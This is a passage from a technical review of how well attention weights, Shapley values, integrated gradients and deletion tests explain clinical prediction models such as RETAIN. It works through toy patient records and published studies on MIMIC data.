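| Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | The average change as codes are added in every order |
| Integrated gradients | 1.48 | −0.48 | 1 | The average slope on the path from the empty record |

The logit of every possible record is $2a - ac$, where $a$ and $c$ are 1 if the patient has codes A and C, respectively, and 0 otherwise. A alone adds 2, C alone adds nothing, and having both adds a further −1. The scores differ only in how they assign that −1. RETAIN assigns all of it to A. The deletion effects assign it in full to both codes, so they don't add up to the logit. Shapley values split it evenly, and integrated gradients split it almost evenly, with −0.52 going to A. The gradient is close to the deletion effects here only because the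 logit is fairly close to linear between C's absence and its presence.

Four of these methods repair the fault in the narrow sense that their scores reflect C's effect on the attention weights. Readers still need to know what each score means, since A's Shapley value is 1.5 but its deletion effect is 1. No pair of scores can both match the deletion effects and add up to the logit, because the deletion effects add up to 0 and the logit is 1.

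Deletion effects are sometimes misleading. Suppose two visits record the same diagnosis. Each would contribute 4 to the logit with full weight, but each gets half the weight, so the logit is 4. If either visit is removed, the other gets all the weight, so the logit stays at 4 and both deletion effects are 0. These effects would suggest that neither visit mattered, although the whole prediction comes from the two visits. RETAIN's scores and the Shapley values both give each visit 2. GIM, a 2025 method for language models, is designed to counter this kind of compensation by changing how gradients pass through softmax, normalization layers and products. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* adapts it to health records.

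The choice of method should therefore depend on its use. Deleting a code and rerunning the model shows whether a prediction would stay the same if that code had been entered wrongly and were removed. Shapley values are better for dividing the whole difference between a patient's prediction and a reference patient's among the codes, because they avoid fractional codes and don't depend on how the network is built.

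### Gradient-weighted attention

Transformers have many tables of attention weights, which *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combines into one score per input. Its method improves on an older one called rollout, which averages the tables within each layer, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers. Rollout gives the same scores for every predicted class and can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

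Chefer and colleagues choose a class and compute two quantities for each attention weight. One is the gradient of the class's output with respect to that weight. The other is its relevance, a share of the output that they pass backward through the layers. With $A_b$ for the attention table in layer $b$ and $R_b$ for the relevance, they compute

$$\bar A_b = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A_b \odot R_b\big)^+$$

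The plus sign means replacing negative values with 0. The heads are the parallel sets of attention weights in a layer. The identity matrix $I$ accounts for each position's old vector, which the transformer adds to the new one. Multiplying the $\bar A_b$ of all the layers gives a table, and the row for the position from which the model predicts contains the scores. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the same researchers later extended the method to transformers that combine two kinds of input. *A Practical Guide* describes a simpler form in its clinical benchmark, attention tables weighted by their gradients.

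The method has no reference input, and its scores needn't add up to the logit. In RETAIN it would not repair the fault. The gradient of the logit with respect to the visit weight $\alpha_j$ is the amount the visit would contribute at full weight. Multiplying this by $\alpha_j$ gives the sum of RETAIN's own contribution scores for that visit, and the method then sets negative sums to 0. Visit 2 of the toy patient again gets 0, and including the relevance would not change this because the visit's gradient is 0. The calculation starts after softmax, so it does not reflect that more weight for one visit means less for another. In a transformer with many layers, the gradient for an early layer passes through the softmax of the later ones, so the method captures some of this competition.

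The method also leaves out negative evidence. A drug that lowers the predicted risk of heart failure scores 0, just like a code with no effect. If a model has separate outputs for "heart failure" and "no heart failure", running the method for both would show some of the missing evidence.

### Splitting a recurrent network's state

Contextual decomposition was made for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, and can score several visits as a group. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, split the network's state at every step into a part that comes only from the chosen inputs and a remainder:

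$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{q}_t$$

An LSTM multiplies vectors called gates, which control what it stores and forgets. Expanding a product of two such sums gives four terms. The product of the two chosen parts goes to $\mathbf{r}_t$, while the terms that mix chosen and other inputs go to $\mathbf{q}_t$. Functions such as tanh need an approximation first. For a sum $y_1 + y_2$, Murdoch and colleagues give $y_1$ the share

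$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

This is a Shapley value for one step. For $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = 1$, the shares are 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to tanh(3) ≈ 1.00. After the last step, the output weights turn $\mathbf{r}_T$ into the group's score. Chaining these steps doesn't give the Shapley value of the whole network, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the result only approximates an input's effect on the prediction.

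Because mixed terms go to the remainder, a visit that matters only in combination with another may score near 0 alone and high as part of a pair. Murdoch and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "used to be my favorite". Their method scores "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while the methods they compared it with score "favorite" as neutral or negative. They count this against the other methods, but "favorite" may well make this review more negative in context. If so, a negative deletion effect is correct, and the two kinds of score measure different things.

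*Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs* (AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 11,071 American children who had respiratory symptoms before the age of five. The networks predicted which of them would have an asthma diagnosis after the age of six. To find the most predictive period, AlSaad and colleagues scored every run of consecutive visits of certain chosen lengths. For one child with 14 visits, no single visit stood out, but visits 1 to 4 together had the highest score. Those visits included diagnoses of congenital anomalies, asthma, sleep disorders and breathing symptoms.

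As a check, AlSaad and colleagues ranked visits by the odds ratios from a logistic regression. The regression ranked the visit with the highest decomposition score first for 60% of patients and in its top three for 90%. Agreement with a simpler model is limited evidence about what the network does, particularly when that model predicts much worse, as it did here. If the network had learned something from the order of visits, a faithful score should sometimes rank visits differently from the regression.

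These networks had no attention, but *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) extends the decomposition to a recurrent language model with an attention layer, using one modified run for each word. The same approach could in principle work for RETAIN, although someone would have to decide how to divide the softmax and the products of $\alpha$, $\boldsymbol\beta$ and the embeddings.

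### Running times on hospital records

*A Practical Guide* measured running times on MIMIC-IV for three models, including StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to a recurrent network. It estimates that explaining 137,778 predictions of death would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model to altered inputs. Integrated gradients with 50 steps took 36% less time than LIME, which would be about 41 hours for the same number of predictions. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients and would take roughly three hours.

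The benchmark concludes that KernelSHAP and LIME are computationally infeasible for such tasks. This is reasonable for auditing a whole hospital population. But 300 hours for 137,778 predictions is about eight seconds each, which a doctor reviewing one patient could probably accept. A sample of a thousand patients would take a little over two hours.

Besides the running time, integrated gradients can be difficult to set up. Murdoch and colleagues had to experiment at length and consult the method's inventors to get reasonable values on restaurant reviews. They settled on a row of periods as the reference, and numerical problems still made about 6% of the results unusable.

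### Training the coefficients to be stable

Instead of computing a better score afterward, designers can train the model so that its own scores are more accurate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do this with self-explaining neural networks. The output is a sum of coefficients times features, as in RETAIN, but training minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_x z(x) - \mathbf{c}(x) \big\rVert$$

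Here $\mathbf{c}(x)$ is the list of coefficients, the features are the raw inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when every coefficient equals its corresponding slope. In the toy patient, the coefficients are 1 and 0 and the slopes are 1 and −0.82, so the penalty term is 0.82. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also allow the features to be a small set of learned concepts. This would matter for RETAIN, because a list of 615 codes is too long to be a short explanation.

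In tests, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On images of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting. With default settings, the model reached 82.02% on data about reoffending, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On the reoffending data and on breast cancer data, greater stability generally came with lower accuracy, but a mild penalty often improved accuracy. None of these tests involved sequences of visits, so they don't measure how the penalty would affect RETAIN's accuracy.

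The penalty can also miss the effect of deleting a medical code, because it compares coefficients with slopes at the training records, while deleting a code changes its entry from 1 to 0. Suppose the raw attention score of visit 2 rose in an S-shaped curve as C's entry went from 0 to 1, flat at both ends. C's slope would then be 0 in every real record, and so would the penalty, yet deleting C would still change the toy patient's logit by 1. A penalty on the difference between the coefficients with and without a code would fit these data better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose comparing neighboring examples for discrete inputs, but to measure stability rather than as part of training.

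### Teaching the model what absence means

Deletion and reference inputs are hard to interpret if the model has never seen anything like them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this during training. Its language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked words, so it learns how to respond when information is missing. A clinical model could learn the same from records with randomly masked codes. The mask would then distinguish an unknown code from one that nobody recorded, which a plain 0 can't do.

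Steerling-8B also has a layer of named concepts whose contributions add up exactly to each logit. These contributions call for the same caution as RETAIN's, because the strength of each concept still depends on the whole input. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that doesn't grow with the size of the model. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation, but this comparison can't separate the penalty for interpretability from the effect of less training.

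### Models with constant coefficients

In an additive model, such as logistic regression, a code's term doesn't depend on the rest of the record. With an empty record as the reference, a code's contribution score in logistic regression equals its deletion effect, gradient times input, integrated gradients value and Shapley value, so the fault cannot occur.

Additive models can still use time, for example by giving a diagnosis one coefficient if it is recent and another if it is several years old. But they can't represent one code changing the effect of another. An additive model fitted to the toy patient's four possible records has coefficients of 1.5 for A and −0.5 for C, and its logit is off by 0.25 for every record.

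How much accuracy models lose by using constant coefficients depends on the data. In the studies described earlier, RETAIN's lead over logistic regression ranged from nothing to 0.08. AlSaad and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.831 for the LSTM and 0.702 for logistic regression, one of the larger gaps in this literature. That gap overstates the loss from constant coefficients, because their regression also ignored the order of visits. Fitting an additive model with separate coefficients for recent and old codes would show how much of the gap comes from timing and how much from interactions between codes.

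If interactions matter, designers can add terms for selected pairs of codes. One such term, with a coefficient of −1 for A and C together, reproduces the toy patient's logits exactly and shows the interaction separately instead of folding it into another code's score. Choosing the pairs is difficult because a list of 615 codes has 188,805 possible pairs.

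## Do attention weights agree with other measures, and does changing them change the prediction?

In 2019, language researchers tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and disagreed about what the results meant. Most of the texts they used were reviews and news, but two datasets came from hospital records, and a follow-up study used only clinical notes. These studies tested the attention weights themselves, so their results don't apply directly to RETAIN's contribution scores.

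### Ranking words by attention and by gradient

Jain and Wallace (2019) cite RETAIN in *Attention is not Explanation* among the papers that claim attention makes a model interpretable. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should rank the inputs much as other measures of importance do, and that very different weights should produce a different prediction. Their main model runs a recurrent network over the words in both directions and applies attention to its states, as Dipole does with visits. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, one to recognize patients with a diabetes code and the other to distinguish chronic from acute anemia.

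For every word, they computed the size of the gradient and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They compared each with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the measures agree on 70% of the pairs.

On the two hospital tasks, τ was between 0.38 and 0.47 for attention and gradients, and between 0.38 and 0.44 for attention and deletions. Across nearly all the datasets, gradients and deletions agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words, and that the ranking of these words is mostly noise, which lowers τ. But they argue that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletions. They can't rule out that attention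 agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

Agreement was much better when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple projection, which transforms each word separately. The τ for gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. Part of this rise comes from how they computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so when each word is transformed separately, its gradient is its attention weight times another factor, and the attention weight appears on both sides of the comparison. But agreement with deletions, which require rerunning the whole model, also rose, by about 0.375 on average.

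A low correlation with gradients doesn't prove that attention is wrong. In the toy patient, gradients computed with the attention weights held fixed rank the two visits in the opposite order to the visit weights, so τ is −1. Yet removing the visit with the larger weight changes the logit more. Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not ground truth, and their case is stronger because the deletions gave similar results.

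### Different weights, same prediction

For their other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network's states and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for the most different weights that would move the prediction by no more than 0.01:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\tilde p - p|\le 0.01$$

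The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 0.69 if no word has weight in both.

For many texts, the search found weights close to this maximum. In one negative movie review, the model attended to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" gave the same probability. Jain and Wallace concluded that it is misleading to present the highlighted word as the reason for the prediction.

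When the predicted probability is near 0 or 1, however, shuffling the weights can barely change it even if the logit changes substantially. Shuffling the weights for that review changed its probability by a median of 0.006. A rise of that size from 0.010 to 0.016, for example, raises the logit by about 0.5, almost three times the effect of the two medications in RETAIN's figure. Anyone who repeats the test on contribution scores should therefore measure the change in the logit.

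The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that kept the prediction the same. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify diabetes almost by themselves. Some medical codes are probably just as decisive, so results from movie reviews may overstate how much the weights in a clinical model can change without affecting its prediction.

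### Notes from intensive care and joint surgery

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated both tests on five clinical tasks. Three used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had. The other two predicted readmission for complications among 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital.

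In a test of their own, they fitted a logistic regression to the words in the notes, took the absolute value of each word's coefficient, and used softmax to turn these values into attention weights. They then replaced the trained recurrent model's attention weights with these. The table gives the correlations between attention and gradients, with a range where the two classes differed, and the AUROC before and after the replacement.

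| Task | τ, recurrent network | τ, simple projection | AUROC, learned weights | AUROC, regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee complications | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

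The correlations resemble those from the first study. Shuffling the attention weights or replacing them with deliberately different ones left the prediction unchanged in a clear majority of cases. Jain and colleagues show these results only as plots, without an exact rate.

Swapping in the regression weights lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 on four of the tasks. The gain for knee surgery is unreliable because only 48 patients in that test set had complications. The loss was larger for the 25 conditions, especially in the area under the precision–recall curve, which fell from 0.58 to 0.48. For death within a year, that area fell from 0.47 to 0.41. This measure is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when cases are rare.

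The regression weights used in the swap come from a model of the same outcome and are larger for words that predict it. The test therefore shows that the network can predict nearly as well with another sensible set of weights, which is compatible with its own weights also marking informative words. Jain and colleagues, however, take the swap as further evidence that attention weights are hard to interpret, since the regression weights often differed considerably from the learned ones.

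Attention raised the recurrent model's AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13, but this only brought the model level with the logistic regression, which had performed much better than the version without attention.

With the simple projection, attention weights agreed well with the gradients, yet the weights could be changed without changing most predictions. This may be because the prediction restricts the weights very little. The notes averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 words, and in the yes-or-no tasks the model combines all the words in a note into one weighted sum. Thousands of weights can change in many ways without changing that sum.

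### Weights that a trained model would produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for different weights. A trained network computes attention weights using parameters shared by all texts. Jain and Wallace bypassed these parameters and chose new weights for one text at a time, so they never showed that any trained model would produce them. They had themselves noted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

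Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation, even if it isn't the only one. This defense is weaker if the explanation has to be faithful. They concede that if a model can produce diverse weights for the same prediction, its attention doesn't show how the model relates inputs to outputs.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests and applies them to several datasets, including ones for diabetes and anemia. It reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged patients who have the condition) and recall (the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags).

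As a baseline, they retrained the model with equal weight on every word. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia, but hardly at all for two news datasets. They argue that where equal weights work as well as learned ones, being able to change the weights without changing the prediction is not evidence about whether attention explains the prediction. Any clinical study of attention could include this check.

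They also retrained the diabetes model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between these models. It is therefore less surprising that a deliberate search found very different weights, but the variation is still a concern for a doctor who relies on them.

In another test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, then trained that network on the same task:

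| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The recurrent model's weights were better than those the simpler network learned itself, so they carry information about which words matter for the outcome. This doesn't establish faithfulness, because weights can be high for medically informative words without showing how the recurrent model used those words.

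The adversary in the last row comes from their fourth test. It is a complete model, trained to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights:

$$\text{loss} = |p_a - p_b| - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The subscripts stand for the adversary and the base model. KL is another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes them further apart. For diabetes, one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.41 with the same F1 as the original, and its probabilities differed from the original's by 0.015 on average. For anemia, another reached 0.48 with a difference of 0.017. Trained models can therefore have different attention and nearly the same predictions, although training couldn't move the weights as far from the originals as the search on single texts could.

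Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasize that the adversary's weights worked badly in the simpler network. For diabetes, however, they took those weights from a more extreme adversary (JSD 0.65), whose own F1 had already fallen to 0.690, rather than from the milder one that had kept its accuracy. Using the milder adversary would be a fairer comparison. For anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the two sets of weights being closer to each other than on the other datasets.

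### Setting a weight to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the final layer. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class.

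They then removed items in order of importance until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In models with a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer, ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often needed fewer removals than ranking by the weight itself. In models without such a network, far fewer removals were needed, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Ranking by the product of the two often did better still.

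In RETAIN, that product is the sum of a visit's contribution scores. So in the models most like RETAIN, the ranking closest to a contribution score often did better than ranking by attention weight alone.

The removal itself also has a simple formula in RETAIN. As before, let $u_j$ be what visit $j$ would contribute at full weight and $\bar u$ the weighted average for the record. Zeroing a visit's weight and rescaling the rest then lowers the logit by

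$$\frac{\alpha_j\,(u_j-\bar u)}{1-\alpha_j}$$

For visit 2 of the toy patient, the formula gives 0.75 × (0 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, which matches the effect of deleting the visit. The formula doesn't require rerunning the recurrent networks, but it treats the coordinate weights and the other visits' raw scores as fixed. In a real RETAIN model, it would therefore capture only part of the effect of deleting the visit.

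### What changes in RETAIN

In RETAIN, changing the visit weights changes the explanation as well as the calculation. If we replace $\alpha$ with $\tilde\alpha$ and keep $\boldsymbol\beta$, every contribution score becomes

$$\tilde\omega_{j,k} = \frac{\tilde\alpha_j}{\alpha_j}\,\omega_{j,k}$$

The signs stay the same, and so do the ratios between codes in the same visit. Only the division between visits changes. Suppose three visits would contribute 4, 0 and 1 at full weight:

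| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Contribution scores | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Altered weights | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | |
| Contribution scores | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The logit is 1 in both cases, but the most important visit changes from visit 1 to visit 3. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too. The altered scores describe a calculation that the model didn't perform for this patient, so they don't make the original scores wrong. It would be stronger evidence if a RETAIN model trained as an adversary made the same predictions for all patients but attributed them to different visits. A doctor could not then treat either set of scores as a description of how the prediction depends on the record.

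Shuffling the weights should usually affect RETAIN more than the recurrent text models. The shuffled weights $\tilde\alpha_j$ and the original weights $\alpha_j$ both sum to 1, so the logit changes by $\sum_j(\tilde\alpha_j-\alpha_j)(u_j-c)$ for any constant $c$, which is close to zero when the $u_j$ are nearly equal. A recurrent network applied before attention can make them similar by spreading the same information across many states, and Serrano and Smith found signs of this in their models. RETAIN doesn't mix the visits' embeddings, so its $u_j$ can differ more.

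This is a reason to expect better results from RETAIN, but RETAIN computes its weights from several visits, whereas a word's raw attention score in the simple text models depends on that word alone. The high correlations for simple projections provide little evidence about the effect of this difference. Comparing RETAIN's visit weights with its contribution scores would provide even less, because each score contains the visit weight as a factor.

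### Later limits on the 2019 results

Later papers narrowed the claims on both sides. *Attention, please!*, a survey of attention models, reports that attention weights were essential for explaining models that compare two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The adversary did not produce different weights on these tasks, so the paper used adversaries only for classification. This limits the original criticism but does little to support RETAIN's attention weights as explanations, since predicting heart failure is also classification.

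The 2019 experiments used a final attention layer, usually over a recurrent network, while many newer clinical models are transformers with several layers, so the old correlations can't be carried over to them. Researchers still check attention against something else, although their choice of check varies.

### SHAP and attention in a sepsis model

In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) compared attention with SHAP. They used public data on 40,336 intensive care patients to predict sepsis up to six hours before its recorded onset. Their best model, a convolutional network followed by a transformer, had a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.34.

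Taparugssanagorn and colleagues found that SHAP and attention agreed best on heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, and partly disagreed on glucose, white blood cell count, respiratory rate and temperature. They describe this comparison in words and give no correlation between the two rankings. They do report correlations of 0.91 for SHAP and 0.88 for attention, but these measure how stable each method was across different parts of the data, and a stable ranking can still be wrong about which variables the model relies on.

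The attention scores are hard to interpret. The paper lists scores for six variables, from 0.214 for heart rate to 0.100 for temperature, and they add up to exactly 1. That leaves nothing for the other variables, although the data had 40 and the comparison discusses glucose and white blood cells. The paper is also inconsistent about what each attention weight applies to. Where it describes the model, each weight applies to a four-hour period covering all the variables, but where it describes the explanation, each weight applies to a single variable. If the weights apply to four-hour periods, they can rank periods but not variables.

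Taparugssanagorn and colleagues warn that attention is not always explanation. Yet they say that agreement with SHAP strengthens the interpretation, while disagreement shouldn't count as a failure of the model, so the comparison can hardly count against the attention scores. They also point out that the shared variables are recognized signs of sepsis, which is evidence of plausibility.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that either method is faithful, because two methods can be wrong in the same way. For example, RETAIN's contribution scores agree completely with gradient times input if the attention weights stay fixed, but both miss the effect of code C in the toy patient.

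Averages can also hide disagreement about individual patients. Suppose SHAP ranks lactate above heart rate for one patient and heart rate above lactate for another, while attention does the opposite each time. If each method's scores for the two variables differ by the same amount in both patients, both methods give the variables equal average importance. The sepsis study averaged both measures over patients, so a doctor can't infer from its rankings that the two methods agree about a particular patient.

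## What happens to the prediction when high-scoring inputs are removed?

Attention and SHAP may agree and still both be wrong about the model. In a deletion test, researchers check the scores against the model's behavior by removing the highest-scoring inputs, running the model again and measuring how much the prediction changes. The result depends on what replaces the removed inputs and on whether the training data included records like the altered ones.

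### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a model gives record $x$ the probability $p(x)$, and let $R_k$ be the $k$ inputs with the highest scores. Researchers commonly use two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R_k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R_k \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction falls when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it changes when only those inputs are kept. A good ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) based these measures on earlier work on language models and averaged them over intensive care patients.

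The toy patient has a probability of 0.73. Removing one code at a time gives these results:

| Ranking | Top code | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution score | A | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 | 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15 |
| By visit weight | C | 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15 | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 |

The contribution scores pass this test, but the visit weights fail it. However, C's contribution score of 0 does not match the effect of deleting C. The test misses this error because it uses only the order of the scores. C could have any score below 1 and the table would be the same.

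Positive and negative contribution scores need separate tests. If a diagnosis and a drug have equal and opposite effects, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so comprehensiveness is 0 even though both codes matter. Researchers can avoid this by removing the codes with the most positive scores in one run, which should lower the prediction, and those with the most negative scores in another, which should raise it.

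Because RETAIN's scores are amounts added to the logit, one can also check whether removing a group of codes lowers the logit by the sum of their scores. This check is too easy to pass when the group is large. Removing every code takes the logit to the bias, and that change equals the sum of all the scores even if the individual scores are misleading.

Researchers must also decide how many inputs to remove and from which patients. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) describes two methods for predictions of death in MIMIC-III. One removes each patient's 50 highest-scoring measurements, and the other removes the top 5% across the whole test set. The second removes more from patients with large scores, so it also tests whether scores are comparable between patients.

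Many clinical studies report the fall in AUROC instead of the change in the prediction, and the two can differ a lot. If removing a code lowers every patient's logit by 1, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. If the model relies on a code that makes its predictions worse, removing that code raises the AUROC. A faithful explanation should give such a code a high score, but doing so would lower the explanation's result on a test based on AUROC.

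### What takes the place of a removed input

There are several ways to remove code C from the toy patient, and each gives a different prediction:

| Treatment of code C | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C stays in the record | 1 | 0.73 |
| C's entry becomes 0.5, the average if half of all patients have the code | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| C's entry becomes 0 and visit 2 stays as an empty visit | 2 | 0.88 |
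| Visit 2 disappears from the record | 4 | 0.98 |

The predicted risk rises in every case, but the effect on the logit ranges from 0.46 to 3. Emptying visit 2 shows what the model would predict if the patient had come but nobody had recorded anything, while dropping it shows the prediction if the patient had not come.

Enguehard measured a similar difference on real data. He trained a recurrent network to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory results in MIMIC-III, then masked the 20% of inputs that his explanation method ranked highest. Comprehensiveness was 0.015 when he replaced each value with the patient's own average over time, and 0.109 when he replaced it with zero, which in his normalized data is the average over all patients. He suggests that many measurements vary little within a patient, so the patient's average still contains most of the information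 the test is supposed to remove.

For hourly measurements, one can also carry the previous value forward. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, chose this method because consecutive measurements are correlated. It would work badly for medical codes. If a patient has a diabetes code at visits 3 and 4, carrying the visit 3 entry forward leaves visit 4 unchanged.

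Repeating the test with several replacements shows whether the conclusion depends on which replacement is used. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes such a test for inputs made up of weights that sum to 1. It ranks the inputs once, replaces them one after another, and computes the area under the curve of accuracy against the share removed. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster. The replacement is a row of zeros, a row of equal weights, or the average from the training data. The zeros don't sum to 1, so the model would never otherwise receive them.

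### Repeated and related codes

Doctors record a chronic disease repeatedly, so removing one entry often leaves the same information elsewhere in the record. In the earlier example of two visits that record the same diagnosis, removing one entry leaves the probability at 0.98, so comprehensiveness is 0, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.50. A researcher who removed only the highest-scoring entry would wrongly conclude that the scores don't reflect what the model uses.

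One can rank codes by their total score over all visits and remove every occurrence of a code together. This tests whether a diagnosis matters, which is likely what a clinician wants to know, but it no longer tests which occurrence the model uses, such as a diagnosis recorded in March or the same one recorded in June. Related codes are harder to handle. A record with every diabetes diagnosis removed may still contain insulin, glucose tests and diabetic eye examinations. Whether to group these with the diagnosis is a medical decision, and the test result will depend on it.

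A ranking made at the start can also become outdated during the test. In the example above, the remaining diagnosis has a deletion effect of 0 before the first removal and 4 afterward. Reranking the inputs after each removal would account for this, but would no longer test the explanation the clinician saw.

### Records unlike any in the training data

When a prediction changes after a deletion, the model may be responding to the strangeness of the new record instead of the loss of the code. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, include this problem in their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention to within a chosen tolerance:

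$$|\Delta z - \widehat{\Delta z}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the observed change in the logit, $\widehat{\Delta z}$ is the change the scores predict, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on altered inputs of this kind or explicitly regularized for them.

With a tolerance of 0.5, the toy patient's code A meets the agreement condition because its score equals its deletion effect, but code C does not because its score and deletion effect differ by 1.

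Whether a deletion test is valid for a RETAIN model trained on ordinary records depends on what is deleted. A visit usually enters the data because somebody recorded a code, so the training data probably contains no empty visits. It does contain many records with one visit fewer, so removing a whole visit is a safer test than deleting all its codes. Deleting one of several codes often leaves an ordinary visit too, but it can leave an unusual one, such as a visit with insulin in a record without any diabetes diagnosis. Removing 20% of a record at once could produce many such combinations.

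Removing inputs may cause less trouble with health records than with images, because doctors often leave out codes and the model has learned from incomplete records. But nobody designed those gaps, so they don't cover every deletion a researcher might try.

The validity condition suits Guide Labs' own language model, which was trained on masked text, but applying it strictly would rule out most deletion tests of existing clinical models. It seems more helpful to call the scores a poor guide to deletions if they disagree with the measured effects on ordinary-looking records, and to call the test inconclusive if they disagree only on strange ones. Strange records still matter in practice, because coding errors produce them and a hospital may want to know how they affect its model's predictions.

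### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed another answer to unfamiliar inputs in 2019. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", trains a new model on the altered data:

1. Train a model and rank the inputs of every record in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the inputs in all of these records with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered records and measure its accuracy.
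4. Repeat the procedure with randomly chosen inputs and compare the two falls in accuracy.

The new model was trained on records with gaps, so the gaps no longer fall outside its training data. But it is a different model, and it may use information that the original ignored. Suppose every patient who takes insulin also has a diabetes diagnosis, and the original model uses only the insulin code. A faithful explanation ranks insulin first. After the researchers remove insulin, the new model uses the diagnosis instead, and its accuracy stays the same. Under ROAR, insulin would then appear unimportant, although the original model relied on it completely.

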